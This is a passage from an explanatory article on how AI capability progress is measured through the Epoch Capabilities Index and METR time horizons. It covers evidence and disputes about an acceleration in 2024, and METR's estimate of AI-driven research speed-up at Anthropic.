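A program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by searching for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 real scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Many sets of values fit equally well. For example, adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes none of the predictions. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, a reasoning test called WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit on the original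 scale is about 24 points on the index. The zero is arbitrary, so a score of 150 doesn't mean that a model is 15% better than one with 130.

A single number can't describe every model well. Some of Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. The choice of benchmarks therefore affects which company appears to be ahead. How researchers divide the questions also matters, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence.

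### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt them, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that one can write as

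P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here t is the human time for a task, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the 50% time horizon. The formula has the same form as Epoch's, with log₂ h as the capability and log₂ t as the difficulty. Suppose h is 60 minutes and β is 0.6. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the chance of success is σ(−1.2) = 23%. For a 15-minute task, it is 77%. The chance reaches 80% when a task is 2.3 doublings shorter than an hour, so the 80% time horizon is 12 minutes.

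A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, which the model usually finishes much sooner. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length. METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model solved about a third on every attempt, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for newcomers to a project, who need longer than someone who already knows the code.

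The first three estimates in the table come from METR's original 2025 analysis. The last is METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 after METR corrected a calculation mistake in March 2026. The others are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | |
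| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

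From GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about 13.2 times in 2,475 days, or once every 187 days. METR's fitted line through all the leading models gives a doubling time of 196 days. Growth was faster in later years, with a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

These rates depend on which tasks METR uses. With the older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. METR then added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, which lowered its estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for the newest models. Measured progress became about a quarter faster, although most of the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

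The scale is weakest for long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. In May 2026 it added a warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

### How little the scales cover before 2023

Neither scale can include AlexNet, AlphaGo or AlphaFold 2, because both test general language models. Epoch AI has extended its index back only to December 2021 and advises caution with any estimate from before 2023. Its table of scores shows why. DeepMind's Gopher, from December 2021, has a score of 104 with a range of 82 to 110. GPT-3.5, which the table dates to March 2022, has a score of 119 with a range of 104 to 122. On these figures, the best score rose by almost 15 points in 97 days, a rate of 55 points a year. But the two ranges overlap, so the real gain could have been anything from very small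 to very large.

METR's scale reaches back further, but it includes only three models from before 2023. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, the horizon grew 4.5-fold in 15.4 months, doubling every 7.1 months. Between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, it grew fourfold in 21.6 months, doubling every 10.8 months. Progress therefore appears to have slowed in the years when GPT-3, Codex and Chinchilla came out.

A small error in GPT-3's horizon could reverse this result. If the horizon was 6 seconds instead of 9, the two doubling times would be 9.7 and 8.3 months, which is a speed-up. An error of that size is quite possible, since the change of tasks in 2026 lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The result also depends on the date chosen for GPT-3.5. Using the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 makes the second doubling time 15 months. Three points give only two rates to compare, which is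 too few to tell how much such rates normally vary.

### Tests for a change of trend

There is much more data from 2023 onwards. Before looking for an acceleration in it, Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial scores. They simulated years of models and benchmarks, made capability suddenly grow twice as fast, and fitted a line with one bend to the results. With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected the change within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none, and this rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

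In the real scores, the best-fitting bend was in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units per year before then and 0.689 per year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. This was just short of the twofold increase they had set as their threshold for detection. Given the rate of false alarms, they recommend combining the method with other evidence.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a more thorough test. It used four measures:

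- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems

To each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves, where t is the time since the first model in the data:

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
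| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | One pace for each group |
| Bent line | One line, or two that meet | Constant, or with one change |
| Line with a logarithm | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Rises, depending on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
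| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a fixed date |

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the earlier models only, predicted the scores of later models, then added one more model and repeated the process. It compared the curves mainly by their prediction error over the following six months.

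Suppose the best scores at six-month intervals are 100, 103, 106, 109, 116 and 123. A straight line through the first four predicts 112 for the fifth, an error of 4. A straight line fitted to the first five predicts 118.2 for the sixth, an error of 4.8. A line that bends after the fourth score correctly predicts 123. If the fifth score had been lucky and the sixth had fallen back to 115, the single straight line's prediction would have been closer.

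On three of the four measures, the single line did worse than curves that allow acceleration. The best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. In this fit, reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves predicted almost as well, so the test supports an acceleration but doesn't establish its shape. It can't distinguish a single change of pace in 2024 from a pace that keeps rising.

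A single line fit the WeirdML data best. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in pace hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration consist mostly of mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning.

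Epoch repeated the test with four ways of selecting the models, and its main conclusions stayed the same. It also checked whether removing any one observation would change which curve came first. A remaining weakness is that the researchers chose the eight curves in 2026, when they already knew that reasoning models had appeared in 2024 and done well. Each fit excluded the later scores, but those scores could still have influenced the decision to include a reasoning split.

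### Why Epoch's rates differ

Epoch's publications give several rates of progress before and after 2024. The table converts the rates from Ho and colleagues to points on the published index.

| Analysis | Slower rate, points a year | Faster rate, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, before and after April 2024 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, before and after April 2024 | About 8 | About 15 | 1.9 |
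| Epoch AI, non-reasoning and reasoning models | 6 | 14 | 2.3 |

The first two analyses divide the models by date, and the third by type. The slower group in the third analysis includes models released after April 2024, such as GPT-4.5 from February 2025, and the faster group begins with OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024.

The analyses also start at different dates. The second goes back to December 2021, so its slower period includes the steep rise from Gopher to GPT-4. The third starts in 2023 with GPT-4, which was far ahead of its rivals. Nearly a year later, Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-4. A trend that begins just after a large jump will look flat, which makes the next period look fast by comparison.

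Reasoning models may not be the whole explanation either. In the third analysis, the best non-reasoning score rose by only 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, a rate of 1.3 points a year. It then rose by 10 points in less than a year with GPT-4.5. So models without long reasoning also began improving faster in 2024, before the first reasoning model came out. The earlier rate is very uncertain because the range for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130, but the pattern fits Epoch's remark that several changes in training happened within a few months of each other.

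Since then the index has risen in a straight line. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of 14.9 points a year. On this evidence, progress accelerated once, in 2024, and had not clearly accelerated again by the middle of 2026.

### The case against any y-axis

All of these rates depend on the assumption that a point on the index, or a doubling of the time horizon, means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. One critic argued in 2026 that AI capability has no good y-axis, because none of the available measures is an interval scale of capability itself. A test can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap depends on choices the researchers made.

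The first such choice for the index is the sigmoid. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, it places scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% one unit apart. The cumulative normal curve, which Recht's team used in their model of ImageNet scores, looks almost the same on a graph, but it places those scores 0.62, 0.56 and 0.49 units apart, so steady progress becomes a slowdown. It is hard to tell from the data which curve is right, because both can fit benchmark scores about equally well.

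The critic considers this problem fairly minor. Models' scores on the index correlate at about 0.97 with their ranking from worst to best, so most reasonable curves would give a similar overall picture. But a ranking is a poor measure of pace, because if a company split one large improvement into a hundred small releases, the top rank would rise by a hundred places instead of one.

A more serious problem is that people choose benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, so the tests change along with the models. The index can correct for this only if every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its difficulty and slope, and real benchmarks do so only approximately. If new tests happened to magnify small differences between models, the index could rise steadily while real progress slowed.

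Time horizons have a similar weakness, though they have a true zero and a familiar unit. Each time a model's horizon doubles, the share of METR's tasks it solves rises by about 6 percentage points, so exponential growth in the horizon corresponds to roughly linear growth in the share of tasks solved. The critic suggests that the exponential comes from people, whose working time multiplies as tasks get harder. Someone who is a little better at mathematics may solve a difficult problem in a tenth of the time without being ten times as good at mathematics.

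METR's corrected horizon estimates were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability grew in proportion to the horizon, the second model would have added more capability in under three months than the whole history of AI before it, which would be strange. Taking logarithms avoids this result, but the decision to use them is again a matter of judgement.

### A shared artefact in 2024?

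Both scales show faster progress from 2024, which Epoch AI treats as agreement. It estimates that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024 on its own index and by 40% in October 2024 on METR's time horizons. The critic replies that both scales could contain the same distortion, because on each the harder tests separate models more sharply than the easier ones.

About a quarter of METR's tasks are single actions that take a programmer seconds or minutes. Most of the others require many actions in a row, so, as with GPT-3's sums, a small gain on each step produces a large gain on the whole task. If success on single actions rises from 90% to 95%, success on tasks of 20 actions rises from 12% to 36%. A model that improves steadily will therefore gain slowly while it is working through the short tasks and quickly once it reaches the long ones. The share of tasks solved does start to rise faster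 at about 25%, the point at which models have solved the short tasks.

The index similarly joins older benchmarks to a large number of new ones that appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The critic calculates that the new benchmarks' slopes are on average about 1.5 times those of the older ones, and about twice as high without the correction Epoch applies to prevent extreme slopes. The new tests also suit reasoning models particularly well. An index that gives more weight to what the newest models are good at will rise faster, even if their other abilities improve no faster than before.

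On this view, the close relation between the two scales doesn't confirm the acceleration. Ho and colleagues had found that capability explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, but that would also happen if the same cause distorted both scales. Epoch's prediction test can't distinguish a distorted scale from a real acceleration, because both would produce the same later scores.

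WeirdML is a useful comparison because it is a single test that didn't change, and it showed no acceleration. But both sides can explain this result, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Epoch thinks training neglected the skills WeirdML measures. The critic thinks that WeirdML, with one fixed and fairly low slope, has no join between tests that could bend the trend.

The artefact probably can't explain everything. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.7 on the index, while the best new non-reasoning model that month, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2. Changes in the benchmarks over time can't produce a gap between two models from the same month. The new reasoning models were better on these benchmarks, though the gap may be larger than it would be on a broader set of tests, since the benchmarks favour reasoning. The critic also describes the evidence for the artefact as far from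 conclusive.

### How robust time horizons are

Two later studies tested METR's scale in more detail. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that each doubling of the time a person needs makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian instead estimated the relation from data on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty hardly changes for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Outside that range, the assumption works fairly well. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

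GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour the following February. Much of this twelvefold rise was in the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder, so part of the apparent burst in that period may be an effect of the scale. The later growth is more impressive, because the horizons of 2025 and 2026 lie in the range where each doubling in task length is a full step in difficulty.

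*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded as exact, although some tasks had few successful attempts and others had none. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the ranges for the models' horizons by 14%. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

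The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, as one would expect if the errors affect all tasks alike. Multiplying every horizon by 2.3 raises the line on a logarithmic graph but leaves its slope unchanged. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. If more skilled people did METR's harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the chart indicates. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

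The estimated growth rate is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate, at least for tasks like METR's. Neither study shows that each doubling represents the same increase in capability, and Fithian's results are evidence against it.

### Acceleration inside companies

Public scores can't show how much AI is speeding up the research that produces the next models. METR tried to estimate this from inside one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

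METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The earlier period begins at about the time of the bend in Epoch's index, so this would be a second acceleration.

The main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons for the difference: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models.

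Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or 12.9 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 in June 2026, or 22.4 points a year, which is 1.7 times as fast. No Anthropic model in the table had beaten that score by late July, and extending the second period to then lowers the ratio to 1.5. These figures support an acceleration at Anthropic, though moving the end date by a few weeks noticeably changes its size.

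METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace had exactly doubled, AI would have added 0.8 of the earlier pace and everything else 0.2. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

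The estimate mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold of a doubled pace of progress plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that their risk of catastrophe was low. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, basing this on expected rather than observed progress.

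Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. In October it published *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, a Decrypt article from that month, reported that the company had found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The new model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

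The two findings don't necessarily conflict. The companies may have used AI differently, and each has its own index and choice of benchmarks. Google DeepMind's account also changed somewhat within weeks. According to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders and a co-author of the 2013 Atari paper, told an interviewer in late November that using AI to build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

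### Time horizons and real work

Nearly all the evidence for acceleration comes from tasks with checkable answers. In November 2026, METR added more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker where they had to use judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

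These results show how well models design evaluations, but not how quickly they are improving. Models could be poor at this and still be improving quickly, and a test that every design fails can't measure that improvement. The results matter mainly for the next stage of AI research, because choosing what to study is more like designing an evaluation than fixing a bug.

Even in programming, code that passes a test may not be acceptable in practice. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, either for poor quality or for breaking a project's conventions.

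Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons with data OpenAI and Google had released about their internal work. No one had measured METR horizons for all the models involved, so Naam estimated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The best model available on 1 September had an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam's ratios for that date imply only about 12 minutes of real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

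A constant gap between horizons on the benchmark and in real work would not by itself make the trend wrong. If horizons double every four months, a constant 33-fold gap puts real work about 20 months behind the benchmark. Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the charted trend. If so, progress on benchmarks is only partly carrying over to real work. But four months is a short period, and the comparison relies on horizons longer than METR considers reliable.

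Naam's critics objected that the index may be a poor way to estimate time horizons, that Anthropic may be well ahead of the two companies, and that some of the real tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could have a large effect on time horizons measured at an 80% success rate. If nobody can complete a quarter of the requests at a company, even a perfect system would succeed only 75% of the time, so it would have no 80% time horizon. METR's tasks have already gone through checks to remove broken ones, while requests at work have not.
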